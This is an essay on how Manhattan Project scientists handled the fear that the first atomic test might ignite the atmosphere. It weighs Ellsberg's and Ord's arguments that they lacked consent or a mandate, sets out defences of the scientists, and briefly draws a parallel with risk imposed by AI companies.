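# Scientists who accept a small chance of global catastrophe without public consent: the atmospheric ignition case and AI

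## How the Manhattan Project handled the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 physicists working on the American atomic bomb asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air and kill everything on Earth. They answered the question among themselves, in secret, and in July 1945 their project exploded the first bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, and others have asked whether a small group of scientists or officials may accept even a tiny chance of such an outcome for everyone else without their consent. Critics now ask the same about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

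An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. Scientists worried that its heat, which would be without precedent on Earth, might also start fusion, the process that powers stars. Fusion needs enormous heat to make light nuclei collide hard enough to merge. Air is mostly nitrogen, and colliding nitrogen nuclei could turn into oxygen and carbon and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction would sustain itself and spread around the planet, which is called atmospheric ignition. There was a similar worry about the hydrogen in the sea.

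Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A man who burns garden rubbish on a windy day imposes a risk on his neighbours even if no spark reaches their roofs. If the first nuclear test had any chance of igniting the atmosphere, it imposed a risk on some 2.3 billion people.

### From Berkeley to the test

Robert Oppenheimer, the theorist in charge of bomb design, gathered a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, in the summer of 1942 to judge whether a bomb was a reasonable prospect. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch, Richard Tolman and Emil Konopinski among the participants. Robert Serber, Oppenheimer's former research assistant, had the fission calculations under control, and the others considered that part settled and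 looked for a more interesting problem.

Teller raised the question of whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He wanted to go straight on to a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and it was natural to ask what the same heat would do to the air. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day with the question. Bethe said it "caused great excitement", and that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior.

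The superior was Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Serber remembered that Oppenheimer told Compton by telephone, and Bethe remembered a journey. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), has both: Oppenheimer rang first, then took a train to the lake in Michigan where Compton was on holiday. In a passage that Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reproduces, Compton called ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. By Compton's account the two men agreed that nobody should make the bombs unless the calculations gave a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. (The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported a looser rule, a limit of about three chances in a million.)

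They kept working while they waited. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* attributes this to the worry that German scientists were pursuing the same weapon. Ord adds that if Teller was right, a secret German programme could set off the disaster as easily as an American one.

In the first check, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to penetrate each other and react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too when Oppenheimer returned from seeing Compton. Serber wrote that ignition "was a question only for a few hours". The time is shorter in a later retelling by John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which Bethe goes away, comes back after an hour and says "rubbish".

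A slower check followed at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory that opened in New Mexico in the spring of 1943. Teller assigned the problem to Konopinski, and Bethe credited Konopinski with the detailed work that settled it. It is hard to establish how much of that work was written down before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. The full argument that historians now read, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test.

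Nobody outside the project reviewed these checks, because wartime secrecy ruled it out. Ord points out that the people who did the checking also wanted the weapon for their country, which left them open to motivated thinking. According to Bethe, the idea of igniting the atmosphere went on "spooking" Compton for years because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If Bethe was right, Compton, who had made the bomb conditional on a firm answer, took that answer on trust.

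Meanwhile, the German threat that had made the project urgent disappeared. In a 2018 interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg said that the British had concluded by early autumn 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who then resigned. Ellsberg said that Rotblat kept the reason from his colleagues under threat of deportation. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, places the surrender about nine hours before the project detonated 100 tons of TNT in the New Mexico desert as a rehearsal for the atomic test.

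After that, Compton's comparison between Nazi slavery and the end of mankind no longer applied. The remaining enemy was Japan, and Ellsberg said nobody on the project imagined it could build a bomb during the war. Neither Bethe nor Serber mentions anyone reopening the ignition question for that reason. If anything, the schedule became tighter, because officials wanted President Harry Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam in July.

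In the early hours of 16 July, there was much talk of postponing the test, which Oppenheimer had named Trinity, because rain could bring radioactive dust down in dangerous concentrations on people nearby. Atmospheric ignition came up as a joke, and the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on it. The bomb exploded at 5.30 a.m. with the force of 18,600 tons of TNT and did not ignite the atmosphere.

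That result settles the matter ex post, or judged by how the test turned out. An ex ante judgment is based on what people knew beforehand. Driving home drunk without hitting anyone looks fine ex post but bad ex ante. Most of the argument over Trinity is ex ante, so it matters who was in charge before the test and what they had heard.

### Who could decide

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer answered to Compton, and Serber was formally on Compton's payroll in Chicago. Compton answered to Vannevar Bush and to James Conant, Bush's deputy for the bomb. Bush was an engineer who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the White House agency for war research, and Conant was the president of Harvard. The previous autumn, President Franklin Roosevelt had restricted policy on the weapon to Bush, Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vice President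 Henry Wallace. The Army joined the project in the summer of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an officer of the Corps of Engineers, in command. Groves worked under a committee that Bush chaired, and Oppenheimer, as director of Los Alamos, reported to Groves.

When Compton and Oppenheimer talked by the lake, neither was near the top of the chain of authority. They lacked a mandate to settle the question in front of them. A mandate is authority to decide on behalf of others, granted by those people or by institutions that represent them. A contractor digging the trench for a gas main may know the pipes well, but it is the town council that has a mandate from the residents to decide where the main runs. Roosevelt had a mandate from American voters and had passed part of it to Bush and Stimson. Compton was given the job of finding out whether a bomb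 would work and helping to build one. That job does not seem to include the authority to decide what chance of human extinction was tolerable. Compton could have taken the question to people with a better claim to answer it, and whether he did is the most important gap in the story.

Very few people were in a position to object. Congress supplied more than two billion dollars through a black budget that hid the money's purpose from nearly all its members. Stimson, Marshall and Bush told a few congressional leaders the secret in 1944 to keep the funds coming. Truman, as a senator and then as vice president, did not know what the project was for until Roosevelt died in April 1945. Inside the project, security rules had allowed people to know only what immediately affected their own work, the historian Richard Rhodes writes in the introduction to Serber's book. Oppenheimer persuaded the Army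 to relax this at Los Alamos, arguing that physics needs open discussion, so the scientists there could talk freely about ignition inside the fenced site. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at the uranium and plutonium plants in Tennessee and Washington State did not know they were making a bomb, so they could not have discussed the risk.

According to Carr, the Army evicted ranching families from the test area. An Albuquerque builder named Ted Brown put 200 men to work there, thirty days at a stretch, and neither he nor the men learned what the site was for. Planners set the explosion for four in the morning so that people in the region would sleep through it, though the weather later delayed it. They also wrote two press releases in advance. The first blamed an exploding ammunition dump. The second, for use if fallout forced an evacuation, added that the dump had contained gas shells,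 so people would have to leave for 24 hours. A detachment of 144 soldiers stood by with 140 vehicles to move them.

Even for fallout, a danger the project took seriously and prepared for, the plan was to move people to safety under a false explanation. That rules out informed consent, which requires a person to know the risk and be free to refuse it. The ranchers and townspeople of New Mexico had neither the knowledge nor the choice, and for atmospheric ignition the same was true of practically everybody alive. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that the public heard nothing of the possibility until many years later, and supposes that a fairly small number of scientists and government officials dealt with it. The paper's wording makes the involvement of government officials sound more certain than it is.

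### Who outside the laboratories knew

Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, examined the ignition episode in a chapter of *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He found no evidence that high officials in Washington knew of the question. Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog essay on the chapter, makes the narrower claim that there is no record of the scientists informing any president. In another interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg said that not one of the scientists acted on his fears by bringing in the public or Congress, though he was speaking of the dangers of nuclear weapons in general.

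He seems to be right about the public and Congress, but his statement is too strong about officials in Washington. Part of the evidence against it comes from Serber, who thought the whole business a nuisance. Serber is the unnamed project scientist whom AI Impacts quotes complaining that the risk had found its way into official paperwork. In the 1992 preface to his *Primer*, he wrote that Oppenheimer made "the big mistake" of mentioning ignition to Compton on the telephone, and that Compton lacked the sense to keep quiet. The idea ended up in a paper sent to Washington, where people noticed it from time to time, and "back down the ladder came the question".

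Serber wrote this half a century after the event, and he gave no title, author, date or reader for the document. "Washington" could mean Bush's office or Conant's, but Groves also had his headquarters there, so the paper may never have left the project's own management. Still, Serber had no obvious reason to invent the story, since he was complaining that outsiders kept asking about something Bethe had settled in an afternoon, not defending the scientists against a charge of secrecy. His complaint only makes sense if the question came back more than once, which means that somebody above the laboratories read about ignition and wanted an answer.

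Better evidence comes from James Conant, who watched Trinity from the base camp ten miles away and wrote up his impressions in Washington the next afternoon. *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) gives the text. Conant had expected a quick flash, but white light filled the sky for what felt like seconds, and his first thought was that a thermonuclear reaction had started in the air. He described this as "once discussed as a possibility", and someone had joked about it minutes earlier.

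Conant wrote this note privately, a day after the test, and was not arguing a case. It establishes beyond reasonable doubt that at least one member of the small group Roosevelt had set up in 1941 knew of the ignition question before the bomb went off. Others may well have known too, though Conant did not record who made the joke or who laughed. Bush had come to the site with Conant and shared his tent. Groves stood near Conant in the last minutes before the explosion, as did Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, who had been at the Berkeley meetings in 1942. Tolman advised Groves for much of the war, so it would be odd if Groves had never heard of the question.

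Conant also did not record when he first heard of ignition, or in what form, and the ethical weight of his note depends on this. He would have had reason to go to the Secretary of War if he had heard that the physicists could not rule out the end of the world, but much less reason if he had heard only that Teller once had a wild idea and Bethe refuted it. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, leans towards the second possibility. He thinks that the scientists took the threat less seriously than later accounts suggest, and that Conant's fear was a passing thought in a moment of awe. The joking about ignition fits that reading, as does the fact that Conant moved straight on from the thought to describing the fireball.

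There is very little evidence about whether the ignition question reached anyone above Conant and Groves. The scientists did have a route to Stimson through a panel of four physicists, which advised him in June 1945 on whether a harmless demonstration of the bomb might make Japan surrender. At least three of the four, Compton, Oppenheimer and Fermi, knew the ignition question well, and the CERN Courier describes Compton and Oppenheimer as mediators between their colleagues and high government circles. But the panel's recommendation, as Rhodes quotes it, concerns only how to use the weapon. The files kept by Stimson's assistants do include a letter in which Teller assured Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not set the atmosphere alight, but Teller wrote it on 31 October 1945, after the Trinity test and Stimson's retirement.

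No document shows that Roosevelt or Truman heard of the ignition risk. Ellsberg says that two other warnings from the scientists never reached Truman. One was a report against using the bomb on Japan without warning, written in the spring of 1945 by a Chicago committee under the physicist James Franck. The government classified it top secret. The other was a petition for which Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American programme, gathered signatures. If anyone had written a memorandum to the President about atmospheric ignition, it could easily have failed to reach him too.

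Adolf Hitler did hear of a similar danger, according to the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Speer wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty and had not received a final answer. Hitler, he wrote, was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star. Ellsberg, who dates this to June 1942, treats it as evidence that the Germans knew about atmospheric ignition, while Ord reads it as a worry about runaway fission, which is a different process. The story depends on Speer's account alone. No participant has left an account of a similar conversation with Roosevelt or Truman.

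It is not known which document Serber had in mind, whether Conant or Groves spoke to Stimson about ignition, or whether anybody in Washington learned that Compton had once made the whole project depend on the answer. It is also unclear whether anyone deliberately decided to go ahead knowing that some chance of ignition remained. Bethe and Serber describe no such decision, and in their accounts the question had already been settled.

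## The case that the scientists had no right to take the chance

Ellsberg thought Bethe and Serber were wrong to call the question settled, and that the scientists who exploded the first bomb knew they were gambling with every life on Earth. Wiblin and Harris (2018) trace the career that informed this view in a podcast interview, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*. Ellsberg was an economist who joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the American government, to work on nuclear strategy. In 1961 he drafted the Pentagon's secret guidance for general nuclear war.

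He also wrote his Harvard doctoral thesis on how people decide when they do not know the odds. It discussed what is now called the Ellsberg paradox. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from an urn with a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They have the same preference when the bet is on black, which no single guess about the mixture can explain. Before July 1945, ignition was like the urn with the unknown mixture, because nobody had ever exploded a nuclear bomb and there was no record to work out the odds from.

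### The argument

Ellsberg made his case in *The Doomsday Machine* and in interviews the following year, without setting it out formally. It has four premises:

1. The scientists thought that the test might ignite the atmosphere, though most of them considered this very unlikely.
2. Ignition would have killed everyone on Earth.
3. The scientists neither told the people they were exposing to this risk nor asked them.
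4. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat, so nothing the test could achieve justified even a one-in-a-million chance of ignition.

Ellsberg's best witness on what the scientists thought is David Hawkins, the official historian of the Manhattan Project. In a passage that Future and Cosmos reproduces, Hawkins told Ellsberg that before the first explosions the theorists never confirmed by calculation that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero. According to the passage, the experimentalists would have distrusted even a result of zero, because the calculation could contain a mistake or leave something out. This possibility is called model error. Ellsberg's example is the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force.

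Ellsberg also emphasized a remark in which Fermi supposedly put the chance of ignition at ten per cent. His argument is better without the remark and does not depend on it, since he told Wiblin and Harris that even a one-in-a-million chance was not justifiable.

Hawkins's testimony supports less than Ellsberg wanted. Physicists can hardly ever calculate that the chance of something is exactly zero, so their failure to do so does not mean they were worried. Bethe's and Serber's recollections also contradict Ellsberg's claim that Bethe was practically alone in his confidence. Some retellings go further than Ellsberg. CounterPunch's opinion essay *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) says that Compton and Groves "somehow reversed themselves" and approved the test although the calculations had failed to remove the danger. Compton had no need to reverse himself if he believed the calculations had met his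 condition. Ellsberg can still safely say that the scientists staked everyone's life on a calculation, and that good scientists know calculations can be wrong.

The premise about Japan has more support, but much of the evidence dates from after the war. In *Excerpts from The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that seven of the eight American officers who held five-star rank in 1945 believed the bomb was not needed to avoid an invasion. He also quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study from July 1946, which concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the bomb, an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war.

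The scientists did not have this information when they tested the bomb. Ellsberg himself told The Real News Network that Oppenheimer and the others knew only that the Japanese were fighting very hard, and had not heard that Japanese leaders were discussing surrender terms with the Soviet Union. He said leaders in Washington did know about the Japanese approaches. Given what each group knew at the time, the premise about Japan counts more against the officials than against the physicists. But the physicists did know that Germany had surrendered, and most of them had been building the bomb because of Germany.

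### A bad bet, or a bet with other people's lives

Ellsberg conflated two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that the gamble was unjustified, because the test's possible benefits could not outweigh the possible loss. The other is that the scientists had no right to take the gamble, whatever the odds. A woman who bets her own savings on a lame horse is being foolish, but she is entitled to make the bet. If her brother takes her savings without asking and buys government bonds, she has good reason to be angry even though the investment is sensible.

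Whether the gamble was unjustified depends on the chance of ignition, the size of the loss and the state of the war. It doesn't depend on secrecy, since a bad bet would still have been bad if the public had known about it. The date matters a great deal, because the state of the war changed. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the fear of a German lead had pushed aside nearly all moral considerations, which he found understandable, and that he would have felt the same. He could say this about 1942 and still condemn what the project did in 1945.

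The claim that the scientists had no right to take the risk depends on the chance of ignition, the certainty that it would have killed everyone, and the scientists' failure to tell or ask anybody. It does not depend on the state of the war. If they had no right to risk everyone's life in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, they would have had no right to do it earlier either, although they would have had a better excuse.

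This claim also depends on a moral premise that Ellsberg did not state explicitly, that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent or a mandate from them. This rule would forbid driving a car, so a defender would have to limit it, perhaps to risks that could kill everybody.

Ellsberg came closest to stating such a rule in his last chapter, on today's nuclear arsenals. He discussed a note that Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, added at the end of the book. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy had meant to discuss what could give any government "the moral right" to put its people, and possibly all people, in danger of nuclear destruction. Ellsberg knew of no other time a former official had raised this question. It applies to elected governments as much as to scientists. If Oppenheimer had gone to Truman about ignition and Truman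 had approved the test, Truman would have had a mandate from American voters but not from the rest of the world.

A good enough calculation, or a desperate enough war, could show that the gamble was worth taking, but not that the scientists were entitled to take it for others. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of the Franck committee in Chicago, seems to have understood something like this. By Ellsberg's account, he proposed in writing in 1945 that the scientists break security and tell the public that an enormous new weapon was about to be used. In June 1971 he wrote to *The New York Times* that he had spent sleepless nights over whether to do it himself, and that it would have been right. Rabinowitch accepted that Americans might have supported using the bomb anyway. In that case, as Ellsberg put it to The Real News Network, they would at least have had responsibility for it. Rabinowitch was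 thinking of Japanese cities, not the atmosphere, but the same reasoning applies to ignition, because people who would have accepted the risk can still object that nobody asked them.

### Building the bomb without testing it

Paul Jay, who interviewed Ellsberg for The Real News Network, raised the natural objection that the scientists went ahead because they thought the Germans were about to get the bomb. Ellsberg answered that Germany was out of the war by the time of the test. When Jay pointed out that the work had continued anyway, Ellsberg said, "you could develop and not test."

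Until May 1945, the fear of a German bomb was a reason to enrich uranium, make plutonium and design a weapon. None of that work could ignite the atmosphere. Only an explosion could, and the project had no device ready to explode until that fear had gone. The scientists could have kept everything they had built and chosen not to detonate the device.

The same point makes Ellsberg's refusal to accept any risk less extreme than it sounds. He wrote about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, and asked what chance of it would be acceptable. He considered five per cent, one per cent and three in a million, the figure Pearl Buck had reported as Compton's limit for ignition, and then asked why anything other than zero should be acceptable. He granted that nobody can remove the risk of a terrorist destroying one city with a nuclear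 weapon, but he demanded zero for nuclear winter because governments can achieve it by dismantling most of their weapons. The project could likewise have eliminated its own risk of ignition in July 1945 by not testing the bomb.

There are two difficulties with this. First, an untested bomb might not work. In *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan reports Bethe saying that his one worry before the test was the initiator, which he had helped to design. A government that wanted to be sure it had a weapon would eventually have to explode one. Second, another country could have run the same risk a few years later, perhaps with less careful checking. Delay would not have removed the danger for good, but it would have given outsiders time to examine the calculations and governments time to discuss them.

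Future and Cosmos argues that engineers can be confident of a result only after a real test, so the scientists should have refused to finish the bomb. By that standard, no amount of extra time for checking could justify a first explosion, because the test itself might kill everyone.

### The physicist who left

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did act on James Chadwick's news that there was no German bomb. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had worked under Chadwick before the project. He joined it because he feared that Germany would get the weapon first and the Allies would need their own to deter its use. The news removed that reason. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that Rotblat then saw the project as a danger to civilisation and asked to leave. Rotblat later started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons, and accepted the Nobel Peace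 Prize for that work.

Ellsberg said that everyone else stayed. He remembered phoning Wilson, another of the project's scientists, many years later. Wilson began to cry and said he had never been able to justify not quitting once Germany was out of the war.

Rotblat's departure is good evidence that a scientist inside the project could conclude, well before the test, that the reason for the project had gone, but not that anyone refused to work because of the ignition risk. Nothing in Ellsberg's account suggests that Rotblat was thinking about the atmosphere, and Ellsberg, who knew him only in Rotblat's last years, was telling the story from memory.

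Ellsberg believed that if Rotblat had defied the threat of deportation and told his colleagues why he was leaving, they would have started asking in the autumn of 1944 how to control the bomb and its risks, about six months before the Franck committee did. This is doubtful, because every scientist on the project learned in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and by Ellsberg's own account they then "worked harder".

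### Later gambles

Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that he wrote at some length about ignition because he found it "so emblematic" of the present situation. In the book, he calls the episode "the original readiness to gamble with nuclear disaster" and says leaders of the nuclear powers have shown the same readiness ever since. He titled the chapter on ignition "Risking Doomsday I" and the next one, on the hydrogen bomb, "Risking Doomsday II".

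The hydrogen bomb fits the pattern he saw. After the war, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, both members of a government advisory committee, signed a report calling the weapon an evil thing in itself. They proposed that the United States not be the first country to test one. Truman overruled them. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that Dean Acheson, a senior official, urged the scientists who objected not to resign, because people would ask why. The scientists kept quiet, and neither Congress nor the public heard their reasons.

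Ellsberg then turned to presidents. In the late 1950s he discovered that President Dwight Eisenhower had secretly authorised commanders to start a nuclear war on their own if they lost contact with Washington. Commanders in the Pacific lost contact every day. President John Kennedy kept the arrangement. In 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question asking the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, how many people their war plan would kill. Their answers totalled roughly 600 million.

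Even that figure left out the effects of smoke. Scientists did not publish the first papers on nuclear winter until 1983, so for decades both superpowers had plans that, unknown to their planners, could have starved nearly everyone alive. This is the closest parallel with ignition, because the danger lay in a physical effect missing from the calculation. Ellsberg described the chance of these arsenals going off by mistake, or in a crisis, as a risk "imposed by the superpowers upon the population of the world".

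He thought the scientists and officials kept silent mainly because they valued being trusted with the president's secrets, not because they were wicked. He gave the example of Leo Szilard, who asked Einstein in 1945 for help reaching Roosevelt but did not tell him why, because Einstein had no security clearance and telling him would have put Szilard's own at risk.

The Manhattan Project did better than its successors at examining the danger in advance, which weakens the comparison between Trinity and the nuclear arsenals. The physicists noticed the danger of ignition in 1942 and studied it before they exploded anything, whereas for almost forty years nobody examined the smoke that a nuclear war would produce.

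The arsenals also had a benefit that is hard to deny. Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that only the American threat to blow up the world kept West Berlin out of Soviet hands. He could dismiss the Trinity test as pointless because the war was nearly over, but he could not call deterrence pointless. His case against the arsenals therefore relies much more on the principle that no benefit can justify a risk of near-extinction. Readers may accept his verdict on Trinity without accepting that principle.

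### The comparison with Hitler

Ellsberg often said that Hitler had been more cautious than the Americans. He told The Real News Network that Speer had explained atmospheric ignition to Hitler, and that Hitler's dislike of the idea was a factor in his decision not to pursue a bomb. The network went further in its summary of the interview, writing that Hitler "ended the German nuclear weapons program" after learning that it could end life on Earth. The comparison is rhetorically powerful because few people want to hear that they were less cautious than Hitler.

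The passage Ord quotes from Speer's memoir does not support it. Speer asked Heisenberg whether fission "might continue as a chain reaction", in which neutrons split one heavy nucleus after another. Such a reaction cannot spread through the air, because air contains practically nothing for the neutrons to split.

The passage also does not show that fear for the world changed Hitler's mind. Speer wrote that his reports confirmed Hitler's existing view that "there was not much profit in the matter". Hitler joked that scientists might some day set the globe on fire, but said he would certainly not live to see it. Ellsberg himself mentioned a more ordinary reason for abandoning the bomb project. Hitler wanted to end the war within three years, and Speer told him that a bomb would probably take longer.

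The two sides also had different information. Heisenberg had given Speer no final answer, while Oppenheimer had a reassuring calculation from Bethe. The German hesitation therefore doesn't necessarily show greater caution.

If Speer's memoir is accurate, he told Hitler about a physicist's uncertain answer, and no document shows that anyone did the same for Roosevelt or Truman. This supports Ellsberg's complaint that the scientists kept the question to themselves, but not his claim that Hitler was more careful.

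### Ord's narrower version

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes a more modest charge that is harder to answer. He credits the scientists with taking Teller's worry seriously when other teams might have dismissed it, and he accepts that their calculations convinced them. But he objects that it was "arguably" not up to a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough.

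Ord's version of the objection holds even if the scientists had no doubts. When Horgan asked Bethe whether he had been completely certain before the test, Bethe said yes, and added that it never occurred to him that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. If all his colleagues had felt the same, Ellsberg could no longer say that they knew they were gambling. Ord could still object that a few people had checked their own work when everyone's life depended on it. His objection also does not depend on the state of the war. But it proves less than Ellsberg wanted. It does not show that the test was wrong, since outside reviewers might well have agreed with Bethe.

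Ord's charge has some force even if everyone involved is honest and competent. He describes a problem called the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several parties can take a risky step alone. Suppose five laboratories each judge whether an experiment is safe enough, and four decide against it. The experiment still goes ahead, because the most optimistic laboratory can run it alone. One remedy is for the laboratories to pool their judgments or take a vote. Ord points out that Fermi gave way to the majority in March 1939, when he wanted to publish results on the chain reaction and Szilard and Teller did not.

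A vote among nations was hardly possible in 1945, so Ord suggests two steps the project could have taken in secret. It could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead. This team would have argued that ignition was possible, that it might still be possible despite the calculations, or that even a small remaining chance was too great. The last argument is about values, and there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos had the task of raising it. The project could also have asked a separate team of atomic scientists to analyse the problem from the beginning, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

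The wartime record supports the idea of a second team. Ord lists several simple mistakes that national programmes failed to notice on their own. The Americans spent two years without considering fast neutrons, the only way to make a uranium bomb work, until the British told them. The British mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and the Americans corrected them. The Germans made a similar mistake about graphite that nobody corrected, so they depended on heavy water from a single plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

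The Manhattan Project already duplicated other work. It spent enormous sums on several methods of separating uranium at once, in case some failed. A second group of theorists would have cost almost nothing by comparison, although good theorists were scarce.

Ord presents both suggestions as second best to proper peer review or an international decision. They would have made a mistake in the calculation less likely, but they would not have given anyone outside the project a say. A red team that remained unconvinced would have reported to Oppenheimer or Groves, who would have decided for everyone whether to overrule it.

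## The case that the scientists were entitled to go ahead

Most of the people who built the bomb did not think they had made a decision that belonged to someone else. Bethe believed there was no danger, and so nothing that needed consent. Others could point to the president's approval, the fear of a German bomb and the demands of a secret war. Hardly anyone at the time criticised them over the ignition risk, so most of their defence concerns the bomb in general. It is not obvious how much of it applies to a risk to the whole world.

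### Nothing to consent to

Horgan reports that when an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the ignition story in 1975, Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of an atomic explosion setting fire to the air. Bethe agreed with the article's author that there must not be a nuclear war, but he saw no need to add a false reason to the many good reasons for avoiding one.

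As a moral argument, this has two steps. People owe others a say only when they expose them to a chance of harm, and the physicists had shown before the test that it could not ignite the atmosphere. So nobody's agreement was needed, just as nobody has to ask the whole street before boiling a kettle. (This covers ignition only, not fallout.)

The first step is hard to fault, so the best objection is to the second. Bethe and his colleagues had checked their own work, and nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei react, as Physics Today notes. An outsider could reasonably have wanted to see the proof before accepting that there was nothing to consent to.

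The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists against Ord. It grants that he might be right that nobody should ever bet the fate of the world, but treats the episode mainly as an admirable example of care, especially in a wartime race. The praise seems deserved, but it is praise for competence, and competence did not give the scientists permission to put everyone else at risk.

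### Lawful authority

The Manhattan Project was a government program. On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Wallace, and the president told him to move as fast as possible, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Top Policy Group, the small circle to which Roosevelt had restricted policy on the bomb, supervised the work. Congress voted the money, and Britain, the main ally, signed an agreement to share the project. A physicist at Los Alamos could fairly have said that he was carrying out the policy of an elected government. If he had stopped the test because of his own view of the risks, he would have been overriding democratic authority.

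This is a serious defence, but each of these approvals covered less than it appears to.

Congressional approval is the weakest part of this case. In 1944 Congress voted $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the money, said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. Officials had asked them to hide the sum and discourage debate. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no real discussion of it. Senator Elmer Thomas, one of the few who knew, wrote that he had never heard the words "fission" or "fusion" before his briefing, so he didn't know enough to ask whether nitrogen might fuse.

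In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, described how the department handled everyone else. In a closed session that February, officials asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money to the project. The members learned that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. The officials declined to answer several other questions, and the members raised no objection. But Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what public money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation if he did not learn more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

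Congress therefore trusted the War Department with a great deal of money, but apart from a handful of members, it did not agree to a bomb, let alone to any risk that came with one.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. Each government promised never to use the atomic bomb against the other, not to use it "against third parties" without the other's consent, and not to tell third parties about it unless both agreed. A test in the New Mexico desert was not a use against anybody, so the consent clause did not apply. The agreement contains nothing about tests, or about dangers to anyone except an enemy.

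The British public had no more say than the American one. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that the agreement had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so ratifying it had not come up in either country. In the same exchange, Clement Attlee, his wartime deputy, recalled that the War Cabinet had heard there was some agreement but not what was in it, and Churchill said he did not think he disagreed (Hansard, 1954). Canada had a seat on the committee the agreement set up, and Churchill sent its prime minister a copy for his "most secret information", according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

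Even if all three legislatures had known everything, they would have represented about 200 million of the world's 2.3 billion people. Churchill's government also ruled India, but Indians had not elected it. The three allies could not consent on behalf of the Swiss, the Brazilians or the Chinese.

A defender might answer that nobody could have obtained a mandate from the whole world in 1945, and that officials need only act within the authority they have. This defense depends on whether that authority covered a danger that the people who granted it had never heard of.

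The scientists were arguably entitled to go ahead under the authority Roosevelt had delegated to them. Nobody who delegates a task can list every risk in advance. Roosevelt relied on scientists because he could not foresee what they would run into, and an order to hurry implies some freedom to settle technical problems without asking for approval each time.

But general permission normally covers only the kinds of risk the person giving it had in mind. A family that hires a builder to put in a new kitchen accepts dust, delay and perhaps a cracked pipe. If the builder discovers that removing a wall might bring down the whole terrace, he has to stop and tell them, and they cannot give permission on their neighbours' behalf. Roosevelt's instructions to Bush were similarly limited. Bush could find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but he needed the president's further authorisation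 to start production. It would be odd if Bush had to return to Roosevelt before building factories but could accept a chance of human extinction without telling him.

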